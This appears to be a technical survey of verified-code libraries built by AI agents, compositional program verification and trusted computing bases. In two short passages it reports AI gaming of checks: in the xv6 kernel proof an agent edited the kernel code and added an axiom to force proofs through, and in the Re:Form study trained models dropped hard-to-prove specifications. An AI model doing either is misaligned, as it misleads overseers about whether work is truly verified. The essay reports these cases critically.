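A store of checked proofs can still be of little use to the next agent, because a proof about one program seldom fits another. Suppose one agent has verified a Lean function that sorts whole numbers by their last digit, and another agent needs to sort log entries by time. Both programs insert one item at a time into a sorted list, but the second agent cannot reuse the first agent's work. The insertion code is inside the sorting function, accepts only whole numbers and compares only their last digits. The facts proved about it are unnamed steps in a long proof, so another proof cannot refer to them.

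*VERIBASE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, VeriBase, that automatically turns such proofs into a library. The system started with 4,191 programming tasks from LeetCode and a second collection, all with specifications in Lean. An AI agent wrote and verified programs for 3,835 of them. The agent then generalised the code and theorems and merged those that overlapped, while Lean checked the results.

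### From last digits to any key

One of the tasks was to sort numbers by last digit. Its insertion step works like this:

```
insertByLastDigit(x, list):
    if list is empty:  return [x]
    y := first element of list
    ys := the other elements
    if lastDigit(x) ≤ lastDigit(y):  return x, then y, then ys
    else:  return y, then insertByLastDigit(x, ys)
```

Inserting 31 into [20, 42, 15] gives [20, 31, 42, 15], because the last digits are then 0, 1, 2 and 5.

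The agent generalised this code and its proof in four steps:

1. It moved the insertion code out of the sorting function and gave it a name.
2. It replaced the details specific to the task with parameters. The new function, `insertByKey`, accepts elements of any type and any function that assigns each element a key, as long as the keys have an order. If the elements are whole numbers and the key is the last digit, it behaves like the old function.
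3. It turned facts from the middle of the proof into separate theorems. One of them is that sorting neither loses nor adds elements.
4. It restated the theorems about the old insertion function for `insertByKey`.

The code has to come first because the theorems refer to it. The original specification stays fixed throughout, and Lean has to accept the original task again with the new parts in place.

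One of the restated theorems is that the new list contains exactly x and the elements of the old list. If the old list is empty, the result is [x], so the theorem holds. Otherwise, the old list has a first element y followed by a shorter list ys. If x's key is no larger than y's, the function puts x in front and changes nothing else, so the theorem holds. If x's key is larger, the function leaves y in front and inserts x into ys, so the theorem holds for the whole list if it holds for ys. None of these steps depends on what the key is, so the proof works for times as well as for last digits.

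The agent also removes assumptions that a theorem doesn't need, which lets the theorem cover more callers.

### Merging overlapping entries

Thousands of tasks produce many near-duplicate candidates. VeriBase keeps a candidate only if at least three tasks contain something similar. The agent then compares each remaining candidate with the library and adds it, skips it or merges it with an existing entry.

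For example, one task produced a function that lists the numbers from 0 to n, with a theorem that x is in the list exactly when x ≤ n. The library already had a function that lists the numbers from l to r. The agent did not add the narrower function but kept its theorem in a more general form: x is in the list exactly when l ≤ x and x ≤ r.

The finished library has 1,609 code definitions and 3,239 theorems in about 54,000 lines of Lean. More than half of the entries are about lists. Building it cost about $431 in model charges, including $62 for generalising and merging.

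No person chose or approved the entries. This matters little if an agent uses them only to prove a theorem that someone else stated, because Lean checks every use. But an agent that calls a library function without proving anything about its own program doesn't have this protection.

### Effect on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the library with three language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Max. For each task, a model had 30 minutes to write a program and prove it correct. Besides Verina and VeriContest, they used FVAPPS, a set of coding-interview problems in Lean. They also built a smaller library for each benchmark from tasks outside the test set. These are the average success rates over the three models:

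| Benchmark | Test tasks | No library | General library | Both libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 81 | 63.0% | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| FVAPPS | 100 | 56.7% | 66.7% | 72.0% |
| VeriContest | 100 | 69.3% | 76.3% | 84.0% |
| Average | | 63.0% | 73.0% | 78.5% |

The general library helped every model on every benchmark. It reduced the average time per task from 1,117 to 970 seconds, and both libraries together reduced it to 805. Attempts that ran out of time count as 1,800 seconds, so part of this saving reflects the higher success rate. Costs did not fall reliably. With the general library, DeepSeek V4 Pro's costs rose by between 18% and 33% because the model also had to read the search results.

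A higher success rate doesn't prove that models reuse what is in a library. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) described a mathematics system that had collected 22,532 "skills", including many lemmas its developers considered broadly useful. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined the system's final solutions and found only one lemma that appeared word for word in two of them. A version of the system that could not share lemmas between problems did about as well. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) also looked for looser reuse, where a model adapts parts of an old lemma, and found no evidence of it.

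The evidence for VeriBase is better. With both libraries, the models succeeded in 661 of 843 attempts, 130 more than without a library. Of the successful solutions, 117 named a library function, 173 named a library theorem, and 83 did both, so at most 207 (31%) named any entry. Actual use may be higher, since Lean's tactics can apply a theorem that the solution doesn't name.

In one case, a task about the number of chairs in a waiting room had produced a function that finds the largest number in a list, along with two theorems about it. GLM 5.2 used all three to find which interval to remove from a set so that the rest cover as much as possible. It finished in 213 seconds, but had run out of time without the libraries.

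Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline to find out which of them mattered. They did this with GLM 5.2 on the 100 VeriContest tasks:

| What the agent could search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No library | 69 |
| The original solutions, unchanged | 72 |
| A library without generalisation | 71 |
| Generalised entries without merging | 65 |
| Only theorems that don't mention library code | 74 |
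| Only code | 75 |
| The complete library | 85 |

With 100 tasks and one model, differences of three or four tasks may be chance, but the model solved 13 more tasks with the complete library than with the unchanged solutions, which helped very little. It did worst with the unmerged collection, probably because the useful entries were harder to find among almost three times as many as in the complete library.

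### When searching a library does not help

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, had less success with a library. Their agents wrote programs with loops and changing variables and proved them correct in Lean, with help from an SMT solver. Early runs suggested that the models didn't know Lean's standard library well enough, so the team gave them two tools for searching that library and Mathlib, Lean's large collection of mathematics. The agents used more computation because they spent extra turns searching and summarising, but their success rate did not improve. The paper gives no figures for this comparison.

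The contents of the libraries could explain the different results. Mathlib is public and widely used for training, so models may already have learned much of what a search would return. Mathlib also mainly covers mathematics, while VeriBase's entries come from programming tasks similar to those in the tests.

The rules also differed. WybeCoder's agents had to write the loops themselves, and a second model rejected programs that used a ready-made Lean function to do the main work. The agents could therefore use library theorems in their proofs but seldom library code in their programs. In VeriBase's tests, providing theorems without their code led to only five more solved tasks than providing no library. Running WybeCoder with VeriBase's library would help separate these explanations.

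### Long chains of definitions

Libraries also create dependencies. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and programming languages. On average, a theorem depends directly or indirectly on 37.9 definitions and lemmas from its own project, compared with 3 in Verina. These dependencies often form chains. For example, a theorem about running a program may refer to a definition of "execute", which depends on "step", which depends on "evaluate".

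Gemini 3 Pro solved fewer tasks as the chains became longer:

| Longest chain | Given only the relevant definitions and lemmas | Given the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| 4 to 6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |

For the middle column, Xin and colleagues gave the model the relevant material from the human proof, so it had nothing to search for. It still failed on 59% of all tasks, which better search alone would not have solved. The model is about a year old, so the scores are out of date. Theorems at the end of long chains may also be harder for other reasons, and the correlation between chain length and failure is only moderate.

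A good lemma can let a proof skip part of such a chain. A proof about sorting can use the theorem about `insertByKey` instead of examining how insertion works. On 100 of Xin and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 41% to 65% when it was also given the earlier lemmas from the same file. In *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) likewise found that models proved more theorems from two Rocq projects when given the definitions and theorems that the original proofs used.

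Zhang and colleagues tested whether VeriBase could replace human-written supporting theorems. They deleted these theorems from the VeriSoftBench projects, had VeriBase build new ones from 183 of the tasks, and tested the models on 100 others. The average success rate rose from 56.3% without supporting theorems to 77.0% with the new ones. GLM 5.2 solved 62% of the tasks without supporting theorems, 81% with VeriBase's and 84% with the human-written ones.

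VeriBase came close to the human result in this test, but people had already chosen the projects' definitions, which stayed in place, and the statements to prove. An agent starting a new project has to choose both, and poor choices could lead to longer chains.

### Verified cryptography in Firefox, Linux and Python

The best evidence of reuse outside benchmarks comes from HACL\*, a library of verified cryptographic code, and EverCrypt, which combines it with faster assembly code behind a common interface. Both came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The team wrote the code and proofs in F\*, a language whose verifier relies mainly on an SMT solver, and translated the verified code into C.

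*Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) looks back on the project after nine years. Firefox gets about 17 algorithms from HACL\* through Mozilla's security library. The Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections, uses EverCrypt's code for agreeing on keys. Python adopted HACL\*'s hash functions and its code for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages. Other users include the Tezos blockchain and the voting software ElectionGuard.

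HACL\* depends on generalised proofs much as VeriBase does. For one message-encryption standard, which combines three kinds of algorithm in 24 possible ways, the team proved a single version with the algorithms as parameters and generated the specific versions from it. In a related project, about 40,000 lines of generic code and proof covered 59 variants of a protocol for exchanging keys.

Finished proofs were not enough to get the code into other products. Brzuska and colleagues describe what else it took:

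- Adopters could copy a few files for the algorithms they wanted and didn't have to take the whole library.
- The C code had to be readable, so that companies could review it and maintain it without the team. Even missing parentheses caused complaints.
- It had to be about as fast as the unverified code it replaced.
- Different developers had used four conventions for reporting errors, and the team had to settle on one.
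- The original proofs did not fully account for a computer running out of memory. Python needed the code to handle this, so the team changed both the code and the proofs.

Most programs that call HACL\* are unverified, so nobody has proved that they meet its preconditions. The team therefore turned preconditions into checks that run with each call. A verified caller can also use the library's theorems in its own proofs. The team built one such caller, a Merkle tree, on top of EverCrypt. A Merkle tree summarises a large set of data in one short hash. The team proved that anyone who finds two different sets of data with the same summary has also found two different inputs with the same hash, which is practically impossible with a good hash function.

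Some of the verified code attracted no outside users. EverCrypt can detect the processor and choose the fastest implementation, but by 2025 no outside user had asked for this. Most users already had their own unverified code that did this and recognised more processors. Python's developers instead wanted one interface to six related hash functions, so the team had to add one.

Brzuska and colleagues tried to prove TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, secure by reasoning directly about its low-level code, and never finished the part that sets up a connection. In hindsight, they think it might have helped to relate the code to a simpler model first and then prove the model secure, as they had done for HACL\*. They also found that some adopters would have been easier to persuade if the team had verified code in a mainstream language directly.

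Adopters still have to keep their copies up to date. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, includes a script that fetches new versions of HACL\*. In October 2025, CPython's developers updated their copy to fix a memory leak in HMAC.

### Skills that have passed a test

Many AI agents also keep libraries of code that nobody has verified. An early example was Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. Voyager wrote JavaScript functions for things it had learned to do, stored them as "skills" and later searched for them by description, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems.

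*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025) presents a newer system that turns the steps of a completed task into a program. It then reruns the task with that program and adds the program to the library if the run passes its checks. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) tests skills for scientific work more broadly, checking that each skill runs as described, accepts all the inputs it should and gives stable results on controlled data. The paper calls this a "minimum standard of executability and robustness".

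Suppose an agent stores a JavaScript function that sorts integers by last digit. The function computes the last digit as `n % 10` and passes a test on [31, 20, 42]. A later user sorts [20, −17, 42]. The right answer is [20, 42, −17], because the last digits are 0, 2 and 7. But in JavaScript, −17 % 10 is −7, so the function puts −17 first. The Lean version in VeriBase takes the absolute value before computing the last digit. An agent trying to prove the JavaScript version correct for all integers would have failed until it added the same step.

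In Hoare's terms, a passed test supports a triple whose precondition allows only the tested inputs. A later user may assume that the skill worked on those inputs and can run in a similar environment. For any other input, the test gives a reason to expect the right result but doesn't prove it. Testing a skill on the task it came from adds little evidence, because the skill already fits that task.

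Unlike proofs, tests need no formal model of the environment. A skill may operate a website or submit jobs to a computing cluster, and specifying either precisely could take far more work than writing the skill. A verified program can still call such a skill, but it has to either check each result as it runs or list the skill's correct behaviour among its environment assumptions.

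## Combining verified components

A program that searches a log might run a sorting function and then a binary search, both from a library of verified components. Each component's certificate covers only that component. To prove a property of the whole program, somebody has to connect the two proofs and verify the code between the calls. How this works depends on whether the components run in sequence, share memory or run at the same time.

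### One component after another

Hoare's system has a rule for running two pieces of code in sequence:

If {P} c₁ {R} and {R} c₂ {Q} hold, then {P} c₁; c₂ {Q} holds.

The postcondition of one library component is seldom identical to the precondition of the next. The rule of consequence still allows the two to be combined in sequence if the first component's postcondition implies the second's precondition.

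The sorting function guarantees that its result is in ascending order and contains exactly the entries of the original log. Binary search requires only ascending order, so it can run on this result, but the program as a whole also requires the entries to be the same. If a faulty sort always returned an empty list, that list would count as sorted, and the search would correctly find nothing in it, even when the entry was in the log.

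Verification can fail when two components are combined, even if the code of both is correct. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that adds up the digits of a number. It never returns a negative number, but its postcondition doesn't include this guarantee. The next function requires a non-negative input, so Dafny rejects the combined program. Somebody has to add "the result is at least 0" to the postcondition and prove it, and then every later caller can use it.

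Preconditions can be incomplete too. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) gives an example of a function that reads four bytes from an address p without checking any length. An agent first proposed the precondition that p is not null, which isn't enough because a read starting at byte 4 of a 6-byte packet goes two bytes past the end. The agent then strengthened the precondition to require four readable bytes at p, and a checker confirmed that the function is safe under it. Every caller now has to establish this condition, for example by comparing the read position with the packet's length.

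### Components that share memory

A caller also needs to know what a component doesn't change. *VERDICT* (2026) illustrates this with a function that reverses an array by calling `swap`, which exchanges two elements. To reverse [1, 2, 3, 4], the program swaps the outer elements, giving [4, 2, 3, 1], and then the inner ones, giving [4, 3, 2, 1]. The result is right only if the second swap doesn't change the 4 and the 1. The specification of `swap` therefore includes a frame condition, a guarantee that it changes only the two elements it exchanges.

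Listing everything that a component leaves unchanged is impossible if it has to work in programs nobody has written yet. Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, avoids such lists with the frame rule:

If {P} c {Q} holds, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R} holds.

The star means that the two conditions hold for separate parts of memory. P describes all the memory that c may touch, so whatever R states about the rest is still true afterwards. (The original rule also forbids c to assign to any variable that R mentions.)

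Suppose the cells at memory addresses x and y both contain 1, and c writes 2 to the cell at x. The cell at y still contains 1 unless x and y are the same address. If the rule used an ordinary "and" instead of the star, it would also apply when the addresses are the same, and its conclusion could be false. The star requires the addresses to differ, so a caller has to prove that they do before using the rule.

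### Components that run at the same time

A precondition only has to hold when a component is called. If two components run at the same time, each also depends on what the other does while both are running. Assume-guarantee reasoning handles this by proving that each component meets its guarantees as long as the others meet theirs.

Suppose two components take turns sending each other messages, and each has room for 1,000 bytes. Each is guaranteed never to send more than 1,000 bytes, provided that it never receives more. Although each guarantee relies on the other, together they ensure that no message is too long. The first message is short enough because its sender has received nothing yet. Every later message depends only on earlier ones, which were all short enough, so it is short enough too.

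The same pattern fails for a cache and a database that each report "ready" as soon as the other has. If the database eventually reports ready, the cache does too, and vice versa. Combining the proofs of these two claims in the same way as the proofs about messages would lead to the conclusion that both components eventually become ready, but both wait forever. The two claims still hold because "p implies q" and "q implies p" are both true when p and q are both false.

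If a message were ever too long, there would have to be a first such message, and everything before it would have been fine. The argument about messages rules out that first failure. A promise that something will eventually happen has no first moment at which it is broken, so there is nothing to rule out. A sound rule for two components A and B requires proofs of three things:

- Both promises hold at the start.
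- If B's promise has held for the first k steps, A's holds for the first k + 1.
- If A's promise has held for the first k steps, B's holds for the first k + 1.

It follows by induction that both promises always hold. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a rule of this kind in 1981. For promises about what eventually happens, one component's promise must hold without depending on the other's. For example, if the database reports that it is ready within ten seconds whatever the cache does, the proof about the cache can use that fact.

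Ordinary functions can have the same problem:

```
f(n): return g(n)
g(n): return f(n)
```

Suppose two functions call each other forever with the same argument n, and each has the postcondition that its result is 42. If each proof may use the other function's postcondition, both proofs succeed in Hoare's system, because his triples cover only runs that finish. Dafny rejects the pair because it requires some quantity that decreases with every call and cannot decrease forever, and here n stays the same.

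### Deadlock, budgets and secrets

Some properties of a whole system don't follow from the usual proofs about its parts, even if those proofs fit together.

Components that always finish when run alone can deadlock when run together, each waiting for the other forever. Suppose a payment component locks the accounts and then the log, while a reporting component locks the log and then the accounts. If they run together, the first may hold the accounts and wait for the log while the second holds the log and waits for the accounts. The usual remedy is to choose a single order for the whole system in which every component must take its locks.

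Combining verified components can also break limits on time and memory. Three components that each finish within 40 milliseconds can together exceed a limit of 100. If every specification stated such a limit, a proof could add the limits up, though components that compete for the same processor may run more slowly than they do alone. Most specifications state no limit. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had an agent write verified Dafny programs for competition problems, translated them into Python and ran the original tests. Of 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 43 ran out of time or memory, as did 46 of 52 solutions to medium ones. None gave a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python accounts for some of the slowness, but the agent also had no reason to prefer a fast algorithm to one that was easy to verify.

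Confidentiality is the least obvious case. Call a system secure if someone who sees only its public events can learn nothing about its secret inputs. Daryl McCullough showed in *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988) that two systems can each be secure in this sense and still leak when connected. Slightly simplified, his example works like this:

1. System A receives secret messages and also sends secret messages at random. At some point it publicly announces "stop". It then publicly reports whether the number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even.
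2. System B does the same, except that it waits for somebody else to announce "stop".

When A reports "odd", an observer learns nothing about its inputs, because A may have sent any number of random messages. The same is true of B. The two are then connected so that all of A's random messages go to B, all of B's go to A, and B stops when A does. Only A still receives messages from outside.

| Secret messages from outside | Messages between A and B | A's count | B's count | Public reports |
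|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | even, even |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | odd, even |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | even, odd |

If the two reports differ, an odd number of secret messages came from outside. The random messages previously hid this, but both systems now count the same ones, so they cancel out.

McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which a system of connected parts has if each part does. System B lacks this property because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes B's report, and B has no time to send another message that would hide the change. A library that guarantees confidentiality would have to require a property like this of every component, even those that seem secure on their own.

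### How well models write specifications that fit together

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, DafnyComp, to test whether language models can write specifications that work across several functions. They took fairly complicated functions from LeetCode solutions and chained two to five of them together, so that each function's output was the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains into verified Dafny programs. The team then deleted the preconditions, postconditions and other parts of each function's contract, and asked 13 models to write them again so that Dafny could verify the whole program.

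The models could write valid Dafny but almost never a set of contracts that held together. The revised version, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), has 300 chains and 100 programs with more complicated structures. The best model succeeded on 2% of the chains within eight attempts, and most stayed below 1%. Models had verified more than 58% of programs in older benchmarks with single functions. (The 2025 version gave an average of 3.69% for chains, a figure that other papers quote, but the results table in that version averages about 1.3%.)

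In the 2025 version, the team examined 900 failures. In 39.2% of them, a contract was too weak, too strong or incomplete for the neighbouring functions, like the missing "at least 0" in the digit example. In 21.7%, the specification or proof hints contradicted the code. In one such case, Dafny had to prove that 0 ≥ 1. Another 14.1% involved errors in multi-step reasoning, such as a loop invariant that the loop did not preserve. The rest had other causes, such as syntax errors and timeouts.

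The gap between 58% and 2% overstates the difficulty of combining functions, because the older benchmarks set different tasks. In DafnyBench, for example, the specifications are provided and the model only has to fill in missing proof hints. Feedback also matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 produced the original programs, it worked piece by piece, had up to ten rounds of corrections from Dafny, and succeeded on 47% of the chains. In the test, it had no feedback and solved 3.33% of the chains within eight attempts, although it had earlier produced a verified version of every chain in the test.

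Training has helped smaller models somewhat. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that succeeded on 14.0% of DafnyComp's programs at the first attempt, up from 8.3% before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The Claude model that supplied its training data succeeded on 2.7%. Models rewarded only for producing results that Dafny accepted learned to leave out whatever was hard to prove, so the team also rewarded specifications at least as strong as the reference ones. *SpecRL* (2026) instead used a reward based on tests. On a version of DafnyComp, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote specifications at least as strong as the reference in 5.87% of cases, compared with 3.02% for the method of Yan and colleagues.

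Models do far better if people have already written the contracts. Yang and colleagues collected proof tasks from real Rust systems, each of which included the specifications of all other functions. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) proved 94% of the tasks. On the hardest project, without the helper lemmas people had written, it proved 41%, at an average cost of $96 per task.

It may also help to start with a property that the whole program should have and derive from it what each function must guarantee, as *ConVer* (2026) does. *ConVer* verified between 82% and 96% of 45 small C programs, depending on the model, and between 55% and 64% of 11 programs with more difficult loops and recursion. Library components can rarely be specified this way, because their specifications have to be written before anyone knows what all their callers will need.

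### Summaries in place of proofs

Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, replace formal contracts with natural-language summaries that are not proved correct. Their system, NLForge, looks for memory errors and integer overflows in C programs. A language model reads each function and summarises the memory it allocates, frees and initialises, and what its callers must ensure, such as "p must not have been previously freed". The system starts with functions that call no others and works upwards, so the model can check each function using the summaries of those it calls, without reading their code.

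They tested NLForge on 2,786 tasks from a software verification competition, 1,266 of which contain a bug:

| | Bugs found | Bugs missed | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| NLForge with Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 330 | 0 |
| NLForge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 424 | 0 |
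| CPAchecker, a conventional verifier | 1,174 | 0 | 0 | 247 |

NLForge missed only four bugs, which is a good result for a bug finder, but its users don't know which of its "safe" verdicts are wrong. CPAchecker, by contrast, gave no answer when it could not decide.

Li and Song also gave three of the models the whole program at once, to compare with using the summaries. Across the three models, summaries reduced missed bugs from 301 to 216 but increased false alarms from 863 to 948. With summaries, Qwen missed 97 bugs instead of 218, but Gemini Flash-Lite missed 113 instead of 65.

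They warn that if a summary omits a condition or contains a mistake, the method can amplify the error. Suppose a helper function frees a buffer when it encounters bad data, and its summary doesn't mention this. The model then fails to flag a caller that uses the buffer afterwards. It writes the caller's summary from the same incomplete information, and the omission spreads to every function further up the call chain. With formal contracts, the verifier would check the helper's contract against its code and reject a contract that omitted the change to memory.

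### One theorem about a whole kernel

Combining proofs can work for a complete operating system kernel. In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT published *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which describes how they and a team of Claude Code agents verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching, in 102 days. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq and covers the compiled form of the kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. xv6 was not designed to be verified, and the work exposed 11 bugs in it.

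The main theorem is about what a user sees on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, for instance, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, such as one for running out of memory. The theorem covers eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment.

Every function in the kernel has its own specification and proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich explain how these fit together with a function that adds 1 to a shared counter:

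```
acquire(lock)
count := count + 1
release(lock)
```

Without the lock, two cores could both read 5 and both write 6, losing one addition. In their version of separation logic, only code that owns a memory cell may read or change it. While the lock is free, the lock owns `count`. The specification of `acquire` passes ownership to the caller, and `release` requires the caller to give it back. The proof about the middle line therefore doesn't have to cover other cores. By the frame rule, anything else the function owns stays unchanged. Proofs of the function's callers then use its specification, and so on up to the whole kernel, which owns everything when the machine starts.

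A processor never finishes, so these specifications have no ordinary postconditions. The specification of `acquire` states that the machine can safely run forever from the start of `acquire`, provided the caller proves that it can safely continue from the state in which `acquire` returns. This condition connects `acquire` to the code that runs after it, as the middle condition R connects two pieces of code in Hoare's rule.

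Specifications like these can be impossible to satisfy without anyone noticing. If a function's precondition requires ownership of the same cell twice, no caller can meet it, and the function's proof is useless. Many proofs might also rely on an invariant that no real state of the machine satisfies. The final step of the xv6 proof therefore has to establish every invariant from the actual starting state, including the exact bytes on the initial disk, so that the proofs don't rest only on each other's assumptions.

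A proof that got stuck between two functions revealed one of the bugs. The function `iget` takes a number and returns the file record with that number. Its first specification guaranteed only that the record was in use. But another program might have deleted the file and reused the number in the meantime, so the caller could receive a record for the wrong file. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a precondition requiring the caller to prove that nothing can free the record in the meantime. The path lookup code did not meet this precondition because it would follow `..` out of a directory that had already been deleted, which could crash the kernel.

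Another proof got stuck in the function that allocates file records, also because of a real bug. In one attempt, an agent changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, and in another it added an axiom, but the researchers caught both changes.

The proof also covers some system-wide rules. To prevent deadlock, each lock has a rank, and the precondition of `acquire` requires the new lock to rank above every lock that the core already holds. The kernel also limits how many disk blocks an operation may write to its log. At first, the proof counted every write, and the total exceeded the limit. The real total is lower because repeated writes to the same block take up only one place in the log, so the functions' specifications had to track which blocks the operation had already written.

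The theorem itself guarantees only that whatever the kernel prints is allowed. It doesn't guarantee that the kernel prints anything, that it never deadlocks, or that one program's secrets can't leak to another.

Agents wrote the proofs and many of the specifications between functions, but the two researchers planned the structure and were closely involved in designing those specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The success with xv6 is therefore consistent with the low scores on DafnyComp, where models had to write all the contracts without help.

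### Fifty components

Even if all the proofs fit together, some of the specifications may not state what people wanted. Suppose this is true of 1% of the certificates in a library, and a system uses 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore about 39.5%. It changes quickly with the error rate:

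| Certificates that misstate the intent | 10 components | 50 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% | 95.2% |

Nobody knows the true rate of specification errors, but 1% may be too low. Reviewers of the 250 specifications that Breen and colleagues drafted found that 14 (5.6%) needed a change of meaning, though that was before any correction. Expert review of Wang and colleagues' problems found a rate of 3%, even after automatic checks. Finished systems have these errors too. Silva and colleagues mention that a tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems.

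Errors are unlikely to be independent if one model wrote all the specifications. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a bad habit, such as omitting the case of empty lists, and that the habit makes each specification wrong with a probability of 10%. Without the habit, the model makes no errors. On average, 1% of specifications are still wrong, but the chance that a system of 50 components contains an error is about 10%, compared with 39.5% if errors were independent. If the model does have the habit, about five of the 50 components have wrong specifications.

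Shared errors are also harder to notice. Suppose a user wants a report on all payments before midnight, and the model writing the specifications wrongly includes payments at exactly midnight. One component selects the payments, and another requires a list selected in this way. The first component's postcondition implies the second's precondition, so the combined proof succeeds even though the report is wrong. If another model had written the second specification and understood "before" correctly, the proof would have failed and somebody would have investigated. A store of components should therefore record which model wrote each specification, so that a reviewer who finds a misunderstanding in one can check that model's other specifications first.

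A theorem about the whole program reduces the number of specifications that have to match what people want. If the specification of `iget` in xv6 is odd or incomplete, either the proof of the kernel fails or the theorem about the console still holds. People who rely on that theorem therefore don't have to check every function's specification. The calculation for 50 components applies when a system has no such theorem and its users rely on each certificate separately.

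## What has to be trusted besides the proof

A theorem about a whole program is still about a mathematical description of that program. To apply it to the running program, users rely on the trusted base. Suppose a division function with a checked proof returns a wrong answer. A gap in the argument is unlikely, because a computer checked every step, but the fault could be in any of these layers:

| Layer | What has to be right | Example of a fault |
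|---|---|---|
| Specification | It states what users want | The postcondition allows any quotient |
| Model of the machine and operating system | Real machines behave as the model describes | The model has integers of unlimited size |
| Translation into logic | The formulas mean the same as the source code | The formulas round −7 / 2 to −4, but Rust rounds it to −3 |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | The compiler drops a necessary check |
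| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof that 0 = 1 |
| Hardware | The processor carries out its instructions correctly | Some Pentium processors from 1994 got certain floating-point divisions wrong |
| Unverified code around the component | It calls the component correctly and passes on the right result | It swaps x and y |

How much of this a user has to trust depends on the verification tool and on which form of the program the proof is about.

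### Three designs compared

Verus relies on the SMT solver Z3, and the ordinary Rust compiler compiles the verified code. In *APAS-VERUS*, a talk about verifying a textbook's algorithms with AI agents, Milnes estimated that Verus, Z3, Rust and the libraries total at least two million lines. Z3 gives Verus no proof to recheck, so if a bug made Z3 accept a false formula, nothing later in the process would catch the error.

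Much of Rust's standard library has no proofs, so it has to be trusted. Users or the Verus developers write specifications for its functions, and Verus accepts them as true. For example, the specification of `push` states that it adds one element to the end of a list. If that specification were wrong, proofs about any program that calls `push` could be wrong too.

A function written in Lean needs no translation, because Lean's logic can refer to it directly. But anyone who runs the function must trust Lean's compiler and runtime system, which have no complete proof of correctness.

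OSS-Verify, the project on 123 libraries, takes a third approach and proves theorems about compiled programs. The three designs compare as follows:

| | Verus | A function written in Lean | OSS-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is about | Rust source code | Lean source code | RISC-V machine code |
| Proof checking relies on | Verus and Z3 | Lean's kernel | Rocq's kernel |
| Trusted compiler for the program | Rust's | Lean's | None |
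| Main models and assumptions | The meaning of Rust, and specifications of library functions | Lean's logic | The RISC-V processor and Linux processes |

### What OSS-Verify's proofs rely on

If a compiler introduces a bug, the bug is in the machine code that the theorem is about, and the proof fails. Users therefore don't have to trust the compiler that built the program. Lim and colleagues list what they do have to trust:

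- the harness and the exact statement of the theorem,
- the formal models of the RISC-V processor and of single-threaded Linux processes, and
- Rocq's proof checker and everything it runs on, including the OCaml compiler that built it, the operating system and the hardware.

Leaving the compiler out of the trusted part is useful because compilers have many bugs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that machine instructions are presumably easier to model than a high-level language, and that one machine model can be used for programs written in many languages. He still considers the trusted part "huge", because the processor and Linux models must themselves be checked.

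Suppose the Linux model left out that a request to read 100 bytes may return only 60. A program that always expects 100 could then have a valid proof and still crash on a real machine. All 239 of OSS-Verify's entry points depend on the same Linux model, so one such error could undermine any number of their proofs. A fault in a checker or model can affect every certificate that relies on it, so it can spread further than a bug in one library. But a shared model gets more scrutiny than 239 separate ones would, and its owners only have to correct an error once before rechecking the proofs.

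The compiler is also outside the trusted base only for the exact program in the theorem. Anyone who wants to run one of these libraries on an ordinary x86 server must recompile it and trust the compiler they use. x86 is far more common than RISC-V, but its instructions are notably harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what Leip believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete x86 program on Linux.

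### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults outside the proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate data across several computers, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network, files and clients | 11 |
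| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

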